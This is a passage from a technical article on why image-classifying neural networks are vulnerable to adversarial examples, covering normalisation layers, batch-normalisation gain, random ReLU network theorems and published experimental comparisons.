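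Weight decay can still lower the worst-case gain of such a block. If the direction that the matrix stretches most is left over from the random starting weights and the images hardly use it, the penalty can reduce the stretch along that direction while training preserves the useful ones. This brings σ₁/r closer to one. Shrinking the whole matrix doesn't change the gain, because the factor shrinks with it. With weight decay of 0.001, Ye and colleagues found that the matrices became contractive and that normalisation brought the signal back to its usual range. Without biases, restoring the signal this way requires factors below one in the absolute-value network too.

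The argument limits what a common remedy, penalising the weights, can achieve. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, recommend such penalties and attribute adversarial examples to an "explosion" of the weights combined with very high-dimensional mappings. Smaller weights directly lower the gain of every layer in a network without normalisation, but when normalisation follows each hidden layer, only the output layer's gain falls in proportion to its weights.

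*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* proves that, compared with using the same weights without normalisation, normalisation can reduce the Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of normalisation steps if the signals have large variances. This does not contradict the point above. In the equal-width blocks considered here, a matrix needs a large singular value to produce a large signal, so dividing by a large factor at most cancels the stretching.

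### What the first and last layers can do

If each equal-width hidden block contributes a factor of at least one to the product, the first or last layer must bring the total down to 0.27. The first layer maps 784 pixels to 128 outputs. If its input and output both have a root mean square of 1, their lengths are √784 = 28 and √128 ≈ 11.3. The layer can therefore have a gain as low as 0.40 because it has fewer outputs than inputs, even though their typical value is the same.

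This reduction does not by itself improve robustness, because it shrinks the difference between a 3 and an 8 along with any perturbation. It disappears when signals are measured by their root mean square instead of their length. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use this measure, under which a matrix's largest gain is its spectral norm times the square root of the ratio of its number of inputs to its number of outputs. By this measure, the first layer's contribution is at least one, as are those of the hidden blocks.

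Measured in ordinary length, if the first layer's gain were at its minimum of 0.40, the last layer's gain would be at most 0.67. The last layer turns 128 values into ten scores, and no normalisation follows it, so weight decay can lower its gain directly. This also lowers the scores, but training counteracts the reduction when it makes the correct answers less certain. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a similar arrangement, in which each hidden layer's gain is limited and weight decay on the last layer controls the gain of the whole network.

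The pixel scale also matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, MNIST pixels have a root mean square of about 0.33, because most of each picture is black. The first layer has to compensate for these small values, so its contribution can't fall below about 1.2, and the last layer's gain would have to be at most 0.22. Ye and colleagues mention inputs between −1 and 1 as an example but don't specify which scale they used for the figure of 0.27.

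### Whether the experiment meets the conditions

The hidden layers in the ten-layer experiment all have 128 units, so the condition of equal width holds between them. They may not meet the condition of no biases. The equations in the 2017 paper multiply each input by a matrix and add nothing, but the experiments ran in LightNet, the group's own software, whose fully connected layers multiply by a matrix and add a bias (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2016, *LightNet*).

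Biases would allow a hidden block to shrink every distance. A single unit that multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds 1, for example, turns inputs of 1 and −1 into 1.1 and 0.9. Their root mean square is almost exactly 1, so the normalisation hardly changes them, and the difference between them stays at about 0.2, down from 2. The bias cancels out of the difference but still counts towards the root mean square. Batch normalisation would prevent this by subtracting the mean of 1 before measuring the scale, then dividing by 0.1, which restores the difference to 2.

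Some or all of the reduction to 0.27 could therefore come from the hidden blocks. That would be a real contraction, but it would not necessarily make the network more robust, because the unit in the example shrinks the difference between two digits as much as it shrinks a perturbation. Robustness improves only if training preserves the directions that separate the digits and shrinks the others.

The calculation also assumes that the normalisation factors are fixed. This is reasonable for factors smoothed over many batches and then stored, but it does not hold for networks that recompute the factor from each input, as PyTorch's *RMSNorm* does.

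Soleymani and colleagues proved that when a network recalculates its normalisation factors from the current batch, its Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. Their networks have no activation function, their matrices preserve the length of every vector, and their normalisation divides each unit by the size of its values across the batch without subtracting the mean. The proof compares two almost identical batches. In the first, one example is an exact weighted sum of the others, and every layer preserves this relation. In the second, the relation is slightly off, and with suitably chosen matrices, repeated normalisation enlarges the discrepancy until the two outputs are a fixed distance apart. The initial difference can be exponentially small in the number of layers, so the ratio of output difference to input difference can grow exponentially.

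They turned this into an adversarial example by adding a final layer that separates the two outputs. The margin stays above a fixed value, but the perturbation needed to reverse the answer shrinks exponentially with depth. For random perturbations, the median and 95th-percentile gains in their experiments stayed nearly flat as the network became deeper.

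## Batch-normalised ReLU networks: growth at every layer

Ye and colleagues rescale a signal by dividing it, without shifting it, and a typical small change keeps its length when it passes through one of their random ReLU layers. Batch normalisation also subtracts the signal's mean. In a random network, this makes a typical small change about 21% longer at every layer, while the distances between unrelated images stay the same. Theory firmly supports this figure for untrained networks. Researchers have trained the same networks with and without batch normalisation to find out whether it makes trained networks easier to fool.

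### In training and in use

During training, a network processes images in batches of, for example, 128. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the unit's values across the batch and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant, ε, to keep the divisor above zero. It then applies a learned scale and shift. Because the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole batch, an image's output depends partly on the other images in its batch.

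A finished network may have to classify a single image, so it cannot rely on batch statistics. As Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) describe in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, training usually keeps a moving average of each unit's mean and variance, and the finished network applies these stored values to every input. Batch normalisation is then a fixed shift followed by a fixed division. The shift cancels in the difference between two outputs, but the mean still affects the division, because the standard deviation measures spread around the mean and can be far smaller than the root mean square.

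### Where the factor of 1.467 comes from

Suppose the inputs to a ReLU are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU halves their mean square to 0.5, as in Ye and colleagues' layers. Its outputs are never negative, and their mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Subtracting the square of this mean from 0.5 leaves a variance of about 0.341.

A small random change loses only half its energy (its squared length) at the ReLU. The next random matrix scales the change's energy and the signal's variance by the same factor on average. Batch normalisation then restores the variance to 1, which multiplies the change's energy by 1/0.341.

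| Stage | Variance of the signal | Energy of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| After the ReLU | 0.341 | 0.5 |
| After the next normalisation | 1 | 1.467 |

Each layer multiplies the energy by exactly π/(π − 1), so ten layers multiply the energy by about 46 and the length by about 6.8. If the network divided by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation, as in Ye and colleagues' layers, the factor would be 0.5/0.5 = 1.

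Rescaling the scores would not undo this growth, because the change grows relative to the differences between images. Over 50 layers, the calculation predicts that a change becomes about 14,500 times longer, but this applies only to extremely small changes. Once a change is as large as the difference between two unrelated images, it stops growing at this rate. The calculation also describes typical growth, and an attacker can look for a direction in which the change grows faster.

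Labatie (2018), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, followed random noise forwards through untrained networks, with batch normalisation in the fixed form that finished networks use. When the signals are normally distributed, the paper's formula for the ReLU's contribution gives the same factor of 1.21 in length. Normalisation can also add growth. Each unit measures the signal along one random direction, and normalisation divides the result by its standard deviation across images, which magnifies directions in which the images differ little. Noise spreads over all directions, so it grows relative to the signal where the signal is weak. In a simulated network with 200 layers of 512 units, the signal became concentrated in a few directions, and this second effect became larger than the ReLU's.

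### The theorem for wide, untrained networks

This kind of growth first attracted attention as a training problem. To adjust its weights, a network uses the gradient of its loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each signal. It computes this gradient layer by layer, from the last layer back to the first. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) proves that in batch-normalised networks the squared length of the gradient grows exponentially with the number of layers. For ReLU networks, the growth factor per layer falls towards π/(π − 1) as the batch size increases. The paper's formula gives about 1.79 for a batch of 8 and 1.49 for a batch of 64. Without an activation function, the factor approaches 1 for large batches.

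The theorem assumes infinitely wide layers, independent random weights and an ε of zero. It applies to layers deep enough that the angle between any two images in the batch has settled to the same value. It also treats the weights in the backward pass as a fresh random copy of those in the forward pass. Yang had justified this last assumption for several kinds of network in a separate paper, but not for batch-normalised ones. Simulations of 200 random networks, each 1,000 units wide, agreed closely with the predictions.

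The result also applies to changes travelling forwards, because both directions use the same Jacobian, J. A small input change δ produces an output change Jδ, and a gradient g at the output becomes Jᵀg at the input. J and its transpose Jᵀ have the same singular values, so the formula for typical gain contains the same sum of their squares in both directions. This sum is divided by the number of inputs for the forward gain and by the number of outputs for the backward gain. The two gains are equal when the input and output have the same width, but in a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs the typical backward gain is √78.4, or about 8.9, times the forward one.

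Many attacks also use the gradient at the image, because the loss rises fastest in its direction, at a rate given by its length. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports a one-to-one relationship between the average size of this gradient and how easily small changes fool a network.

Batch normalisation does not always cause exponential growth. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) constructed a batch-normalised network that has no activation functions and whose gradients stay bounded at any depth. They also designed modified activation functions, and networks using them behaved similarly in experiments. This is compatible with Soleymani and colleagues' proof that Lipschitz constants can be exponentially large, because a network can be stable for most inputs and still drive a few pairs of inputs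 far apart.

### What training does to the growth

Paik and Choi (2023), in *The Disharmony between BN and ReLU Causes Gradient Explosion*, measured gradient growth in standard architectures before training. In plain batch-normalised networks, the gradient's typical size grew by a factor of about √(π/(π − 1)), or 1.21, per layer. They saw no such growth in architectures without batch normalisation. Smoother versions of the ReLU and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, both slowed the growth.

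Labatie explains why residual connections slow the growth in sensitivity. Each block adds its output to a running sum, so after many blocks a new one contributes only a small share of the total, and the noise it amplifies is an equally small share. Sensitivity then grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. Doubling the depth multiplies sensitivity by a roughly constant factor, whereas doubling the depth of a plain network squares it.

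Training largely removes the remaining growth. The factor of 1.467 assumes that units vary independently, but trained networks produce many redundant signals. Paik and Choi tracked several quantities during early training, and the correlation between activations appeared to be the main reason the gradient growth fell. They also proved that the lower limit on the factor for perfectly correlated activations is π/(π + 1), or about 0.76, so a gradient can shrink slightly from layer to layer.

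Yang and colleagues found that gradients evened out after a single training step, but this is weaker evidence about the network's gain because the same step made the weights grow exponentially with depth. Larger weights enlarge the signal before normalisation and proportionally shrink the gradient measured there, without changing the combined gain of the weight matrix and the normalisation. Paik and Choi's analysis avoids this problem because it follows the gradient at the normalised signals.

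A trained ten-layer network may therefore amplify a typical change by much more or much less than 6.8. The theorem describes the network before training, so the sensitivity of trained networks has to be measured. One such measurement suggests that the distribution of the signals still affects sensitivity after training. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) added noise at one layer and measured the relative error in later ones. Networks with ordinary batch normalisation had larger errors than networks whose normalisation also brought the signals closer to a normal distribution.

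### The same networks with and without it

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks with and without batch normalisation on unaltered images, images with random noise and images altered by an attack. The attacks repeatedly adjust an image to raise the loss while keeping the change to every input value below a limit. On data scaled to unit variance, this limit was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), 0.01 for ImageNet and 0.1 for MNIST.

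Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, first without and then with batch normalisation. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and the number in the name is the number of layers. The WideResNet has residual connections, and its "without" version keeps a single normalisation layer. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the top five predictions.

| Data and network | Unaltered | Random noise | Attack |
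|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6 → 94.5 | 83.6 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 79 → 73 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6 → 95.9 | 69 → 58 | 20.3 → 14.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 90.4 → 91.5 | 60.7 → 65.4 | 32.8 → 22.0 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 98.0 → 97.9 | 93.0 → 76.6 | 66.7 → 22.9 |

Accuracy under attack fell in every row, although accuracy on unaltered images usually rose slightly.

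The results for noise are less uniform. Galloway and colleagues tested publicly available pretrained models on ImageNet, and batch normalisation improved accuracy under noise for three of the four VGG depths. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of image damage, it lowered VGG13's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 64.5% to 43.6%, but the average drop over all 19 kinds was only 2 percentage points. Batch normalisation made the WideResNet about 5 points more accurate on images with altered contrast.

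Growth from layer to layer does not explain these results well. The MNIST network had only one batch-normalised layer, for which the random-network calculation predicts a typical gain of 1.21, yet its accuracy under attack fell by 44 points. The damage also did not increase steadily with depth. In a longer training run on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered the accuracy of VGG networks under attack by 15 points with 8 layers, 10 with 11 layers and 12 with 13 layers. Batch-normalised networks with 16 and 19 layers were about as robust as the one with 13.

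In the theorem, larger batches slow the growth, but Galloway and colleagues found that larger batches made batch-normalised networks less robust. They tested fully connected networks of up to about 25 layers on MNIST, and raised the learning rate along with the batch size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size. Still, the result also suggests that the accuracy losses come more from what the networks learn, or from a few strongly magnified directions, than from steady growth at every layer.

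### Weight decay as a substitute

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that, for many common architectures before training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so larger images would be easier to attack. Galloway and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation had helped this pattern persist in trained networks, and tested this by enlarging MNIST images from 28 to 56 and 84 pixels across.

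Without weight decay, the two-hidden-layer network's accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% to 53.2% and then 47.6% as the images grew. Adding batch normalisation lowered these figures to 22.9%, 8.6% and 6.1%. With weight decay instead of batch normalisation, accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both larger sizes, and accuracy on unaltered images was still about 97%. Vulnerability therefore need not grow with image size, at least for enlarged digits, which contain no more detail than the originals.

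Weight decay also raised the batch-normalised network's accuracy under attack, to about 66% at 56 pixels, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 96.2% at 56 pixels and 93.3% at 84 pixels. Only one of the network's hidden layers had batch normalisation, so weight decay could still directly lower the gain of the others.

### Replications and other explanations

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the comparison on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack in every network. For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 95.6% but cut accuracy under attacks of length 0.25 from 29.2% to 9.2%. Three batch-independent alternatives (layer, group and instance normalisation) also lowered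 accuracy under attack in all seven networks tested, so the cause is not specific to batch statistics.

Benz and colleagues think that normalisation helps a network learn fragile features, patterns that predict the right class but that a small change can reverse. In their experiments, networks without batch normalisation had difficulty learning from data in which mainly fragile features were informative. Normalised networks also did worse on images with noise, which damages fine patterns most, but better on images with fog or altered contrast. This account is compatible with high gain, since a network has to magnify a faint pattern for it to affect the scores. But the high gain would then arise because magnifying such patterns is useful in training, and it could appear in a shallow network as easily as in a deep one.

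Awais and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of batch-normalised networks to the stored statistics. An attack shifts the signals inside the network, so they no longer match the means and variances estimated from ordinary images. When they recomputed these statistics from each batch of attacked images, without changing any weights, accuracy under one standard attack rose from 23.1% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.7% to 69.3% on MNIST. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

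The improvement shows that the normalisation step matters even when the learned weights stay the same. This may be because an attack that increases the spread of a signal also increases the recomputed divisor, which lowers the gain. The figures are a convincing measure of robustness only if the attacker computes the perturbations using the recomputed statistics, since perturbations computed with the stored statistics target a different function. The method also needs a whole batch of attacked images, which a deployed classifier may not have.

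Limiting the gain of the normalisation layers tests amplification more directly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting the spectral norms of the convolutional layers can achieve little if the batch normalisation layers remain uncontrolled. Removing the batch normalisation layers made the networks more robust but noticeably less accurate on the test images. Reducing the learned scales can limit a normalisation layer's own gain, but according to the paper it is better to limit the combined spectral norm of a convolutional layer and the normalisation layer that follows it.

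Soleymani and colleagues predict that batch normalisation amplifies a perturbation most when the perturbation adds patterns that the image lacks. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels and compared ordinary pixel noise with noise of equal energy that changed only the matrix's singular values. A batch-normalised 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 lost much less accuracy with the singular-value noise, as did small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. This fits the prediction, but all the networks had batch normalisation, so the comparison can't show that normalisation causes the difference. The theorem behind the prediction also relies on statistics recomputed from the batch, whereas a finished classifier normally uses stored ones.

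When the training data include attacked images, however, Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation made little difference to how steady the gradient was around an image. It can still interfere with training, because ordinary and attacked images produce signals with different statistics. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, improved robustness on ImageNet by 18.3% by leaving out the ordinary images. In 2022, *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* showed that a 50-layer residual network can be trained on attacked images without the normalisation layers. It classified 74.06% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, 2 percentage points less than with standard training.

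### Layer normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually avoid batch statistics. They represent a text or image as a series of tokens, each with its own list of numbers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of one token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) notes that layer normalisation works the same way in training and in use. Root-mean-square normalisation is the same but omits the subtraction and any learned shift.

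Layer normalisation divides each token by the token's own standard deviation, which can be very small for some inputs even if it is large for every training example. For example, the token (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) has a standard deviation of about 0.008. Without ε and the learned scale, layer normalisation turns it into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and turns (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). The inputs are 0.028 apart and the outputs 3.46 apart, a gain of about 122. Without ε, the gain is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so it has no upper limit as the token's variance approaches zero.

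The constant ε limits how much a layer normalisation step can enlarge a change, but the limit is very high. With ε = 0.00001, a typical value for batch normalisation according to Yang and colleagues, the limit is 1/√ε, or about 316 times. Twelve such steps would contribute a factor of about 10³⁰ to the layer-product bound. The gain is only about one for a token with a standard deviation near one, but a bound that covers every input must also allow for tokens whose numbers are almost equal.

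## Random ReLU networks: adversarial examples without average growth

Batch normalisation makes a typical small change grow at every layer of a random network. Without it, a typical change can keep its length at any depth, but almost every input to a random network of moderate depth still has an adversarial example nearby. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the basic reason: when a function is nearly linear and its input has many coordinates, tiny changes to the coordinates can add up to a large change in the output.

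### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the score rises most when the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 inputs, weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and an ε of 0.25, it rises by 1.96. If the attacker instead picks the signs of the changes at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.07.

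The limit on each input stays the same as images get larger, but the sum keeps growing. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary digital images discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. A linear classifier still does when the image has enough pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks by using the gradient of the loss at the image in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method adds ε to every pixel where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran an optimiser many times for each image. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions, so a maxout network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network.

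| Data and classifier | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is large for MNIST. Changing all 784 pixels by that much gives a perturbation of length 7. A typical image has a length of about 9, and the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found had a length of about 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. They also show an ImageNet photograph that GoogLeNet classified differently after an invisible change with an ε of 0.007.

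They also tested a network of radial basis functions, whose units are far from linear because they respond only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%.

The linear explanation also partly explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which the singular values of a single network cannot explain. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a change that aligns with one network's gradient will also align with another's. When the maxout network and a classifier without hidden layers both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The radial basis network agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases.

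### A gain of one is enough

The same effect occurs when we measure changes by their Euclidean length. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of the score w·x to decide the class, where the weight vector w has length 1 and the input x has d coordinates of typical size 1, so that x has length √d. A perturbation can change this score by at most its own length, so the largest gain is exactly one.

If w points in a random direction, the component of x along w is typically about 1 in size, so the score is of order one. Moving x by slightly more than the absolute value of the score, in the direction that brings the score toward zero, changes the class. If x has 10,000 coordinates, its length is 100. If its score is 0.8, a change of length just over 0.8 is enough, which is about 0.008 per coordinate when spread evenly.

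This classifier has no expansive layer. It is easy to fool because its score is small relative to the norm of the input. If x pointed exactly along w, the score would be √d, and an attacker would have to cancel the whole input to change the class. Random weights almost never align this closely with an input, but trained weights may partly align with it.

### Typical and worst-case gain over ten random layers

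Suppose each layer of a ReLU network has n inputs and n outputs, no biases, and independent, normally distributed weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This scaling, known as He initialisation, is a common starting point for training. Each layer's weight matrix doubles the squared length of a typical change to its input, and the ReLU then halves it, so the typical gain is one at any depth.

The layer-product bound still grows quickly with depth. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*, quote a standard result implying that a large square matrix with weight variance 1/n has a spectral norm of about 2. A variance of 2/n raises this to 2√2, or about 2.83, so the product bound for ten layers is about 32,800.

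Without ReLUs between the matrices, the largest squared singular value of a product of s Gaussian n × n matrices with variance 1/n approaches (s + 1)^(s+1)/s^s as n grows, according to *Generating random density matrices* (2010). For ten matrices this is 28.5, so the largest gain is about 5.3, while the product of the ten spectral norms is 1,024. Each extra matrix doubles the product of the norms, but the largest gain grows only roughly as the square root of the number of matrices, because their most-stretched directions rarely line up. *Product of Ginibre matrices* (Penson and Życzkowski, 2011) gives a formula for the whole distribution of the squared singular values.

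A similar calculation works for ReLU layers. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that, for the gain around a fixed input, units behave as if each were independently active with probability 1/2. Removing the inactive units leaves matrices of about n/2 by n/2 whose entries have variance 2/n, the same scaling as in the case without ReLUs. Only the first matrix keeps all n columns. This gives a largest gain of about 7.4 for ten layers around a given input.

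| Ten wide, square layers | Typical gain | Largest gain around a given input | Layer-product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrices, variance 1/n | 1 | 5.3 | 1,024 |
| ReLU layers, variance 2/n | 1 | 7.4 | 32,768 |

The gain could be higher around some other input. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) bounded the Lipschitz constant over all inputs in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*. For deep networks, their upper bound on its average value contained a factor of (2√2)^L for L hidden layers, or 2.83 per layer, as in the product bound. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) removed this exponential factor in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. For bias-free networks much wider than their input, they proved upper and lower bounds that grow with depth only as √ln(eL), which rises from 1.8 at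 10 hidden layers to 2.8 at 1,000. With biases, their upper bound includes a term that grows as √L.

### How a short step changes the answer

The proofs that random networks have adversarial examples use networks with a single output, whose sign is the class. They show that for any non-zero input chosen independently of the weights, there is almost certainly a change much shorter than the input that flips the sign. As in the linear example, they all compare the size of the output with the length of its gradient. This is harder for a ReLU network because the gradient can change between the original input and the changed one.

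Daniely and Schacham proved the result for networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Their proof relies mainly on the fact that a random matrix with many more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a set containing a ball of fixed radius, even after a large share of its columns are removed. An inactive ReLU effectively removes a column from the next matrix. Moving to a nearby point switches off only a few of the clearly active units, so the gradient can't become very short anywhere near the input. For an input of length √d, the score is at most about √ln d, so following the gradient brings it to zero within roughly that distance.

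A year later, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues removed the need for a narrow hidden layer in networks with one hidden layer. They allowed almost any width from a power of ln d to nearly exponential in a power of d. They also replaced the path along the gradient with a single step. The score is of order one and the gradient has at least a fixed length, so a step of fixed length is enough if the gradient hardly changes along it.

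To show this, they bounded the chance that a step switches a given ReLU on or off. For a step of length 1 and an input made up of 150,000 numbers of typical size 1, this chance is at most about 1.3%. The step may switch many ReLUs in a wide network, but those are a small share of the total, so the gradient keeps nearly the same direction and length. Bubeck and colleagues add that a step in a direction that depends on the weights but not on the input would also work, so a single direction can fool the network on most inputs.

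Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The widths may rise and fall, as long as the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The bound on the perturbation needed is still proportional to the input's length divided by √d, but its constant grows exponentially with depth.

To prove that the gradient is stable throughout a ball around the input, Bartlett and colleagues check a fine grid of points and then fill the gaps. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, which would make the argument fail in later layers. But after a layer with 50 units, the ball's image has at most 50 dimensions, however wide the next layers are. They therefore start a new grid at each layer that is narrower than all earlier ones. The narrowest layer also limits the size of the region in which they can prove that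 the network is nearly linear. The adversarial step still fits inside this region, so a narrow layer doesn't protect the network.

Exponentially wide networks remained an open case until Montanari and Wu (2023) removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*. Their result also covers most other common activation functions. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not throughout a ball. However, the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score. To handle this dependence, they split each weight matrix into the few components that determine the score and gradient, and a remainder that is still random. They can then treat the remainder as a fresh draw and calculate the score after a step along the gradient.

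### Very deep random networks

All these results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input dimension d grows. Bartlett and colleagues proved that some limit on depth is necessary. A random ReLU network with at least d³ extremely wide layers has at least a 90% chance of giving nearly the same score to all inputs of equal length. In that case, every input gets the same class, so the network has no adversarial examples. For d = 784, d³ is about 482 million layers, far more than any practical network has.

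The cause is already visible at ordinary depths. ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two signals point partly in the same direction after a ReLU. Bartlett and colleagues give a formula for how each layer changes the angle between two signals. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one wide random layer and 29° apart after ten. By then, the distance between them has fallen to about 36% of its original value, while a typical small change has kept its length, so the small change has grown nearly threefold relative to the difference between the inputs. The linear example shows that adversarial examples don't depend on this relative growth.

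In the very deep network, the typical gain for tiny changes is still one, but the score hardly varies over the whole sphere of inputs. The slope must therefore keep changing direction, which stops small changes in the score from building up over a longer movement. The gain at one point can be used to predict an adversarial example only if the slope persists far enough for the change in score to exceed the margin.

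Montanari and Wu note that this deep network is a special case because it puts every input in the same class. If a classifier puts a substantial share of the points on a high-dimensional sphere in each of two classes, most points lie close to the boundary between the classes. A network that splits the inputs this way would have adversarial examples at any depth, though a single gradient step might not find them. Daniely and Schacham point out that this kind of argument depends on how the inputs are distributed and applies to every classifier. Their result depends on the network's weights, so it also covers tasks for which some other classifier would be robust.

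### Why random noise rarely finds these directions

In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, including the gradient. So if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to reach that boundary. For ImageNet pictures with about 150,000 colour values, √d is nearly 400.

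Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this relationship for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* and extended it to curved boundaries, provided that the boundary bends only slightly compared with the input's distance from it. They measure the bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it, so a larger ball means a flatter boundary.

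They also studied an attacker who can choose the best change within a random set of m dimensions. The change must then be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest adversarial change, where d is the total number of dimensions. An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change about ten times as long, which may still be hard to see.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on LeNet networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two VGG networks trained on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images for each network and between 1% and 25% of the dimensions. On average, the required change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. They also combined copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes into a faint pattern. Adding this pattern to a photograph made the classifier label it "pineapple", although the two pictures looked the same.

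The MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues are roughly consistent with this. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and the square root of 784 is 28. Noise about 17 times as large as the adversarial distortion still left accuracy at 51%. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to Gaussian noise and several other kinds.

The same geometry explains why training on noisy images gave little protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. They trained a maxout network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of digits altered by the one-step attack, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Random changes mostly cancel in the score, so training rarely includes a harmful one.

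*Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that random noise leaves a classifier's answer unchanged. For a linear classifier with d inputs, let a be the distance from the input to the decision boundary and r the length of the noise. If r is at least a, the probability that the noise changes the answer is below exp(−a²d/2r²). With 150,000 inputs, noise 50 times as long as a changes the answer less than once in a trillion trials. The bound becomes uninformative when r approaches √d times a, which matches the factor that Fawzi and colleagues found.

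For a deep ReLU network, Kůrková multiplies this probability by the total number of units and redefines a as the distance to the nearest edge of the region in which the network is linear. The extra factor matters little in high dimensions, but the change in a matters much more. An image can lie very close to such an edge, so the guarantee may cover only very weak noise. The network may tolerate much stronger noise, because crossing an edge usually doesn't change the class. The guarantee also applies only to fully connected networks.

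### What carries over to trained networks

The theorems show that a network can have adversarial examples without average growth and without training. They don't show that trained networks have adversarial examples for the same reason, because training makes the weights depend on the images. A trained network can give an image a much larger margin than random weights would.

Trained networks seem somewhat harder to fool than random ones. The theorems suggest that a perturbation of roughly 1/√d of the input's length is enough to fool a random network, which is 3.6% for MNIST and 0.26% for AlexNet. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for trained networks were about five times as large, at about 17% of the length of a typical MNIST image and 1.3% of the length of a mid-grey picture for AlexNet. The comparison is rough, because an image's length depends heavily on its brightness.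 Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd digits from even ones, after scaling every image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear over these distances. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along the attack direction and plotted a maxout network's scores, the curves were made of long, nearly straight pieces. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path to an adversarial image crosses many linear regions, usually more than a path in a random direction, and concludes that the linear explanation of adversarial examples is wrong.

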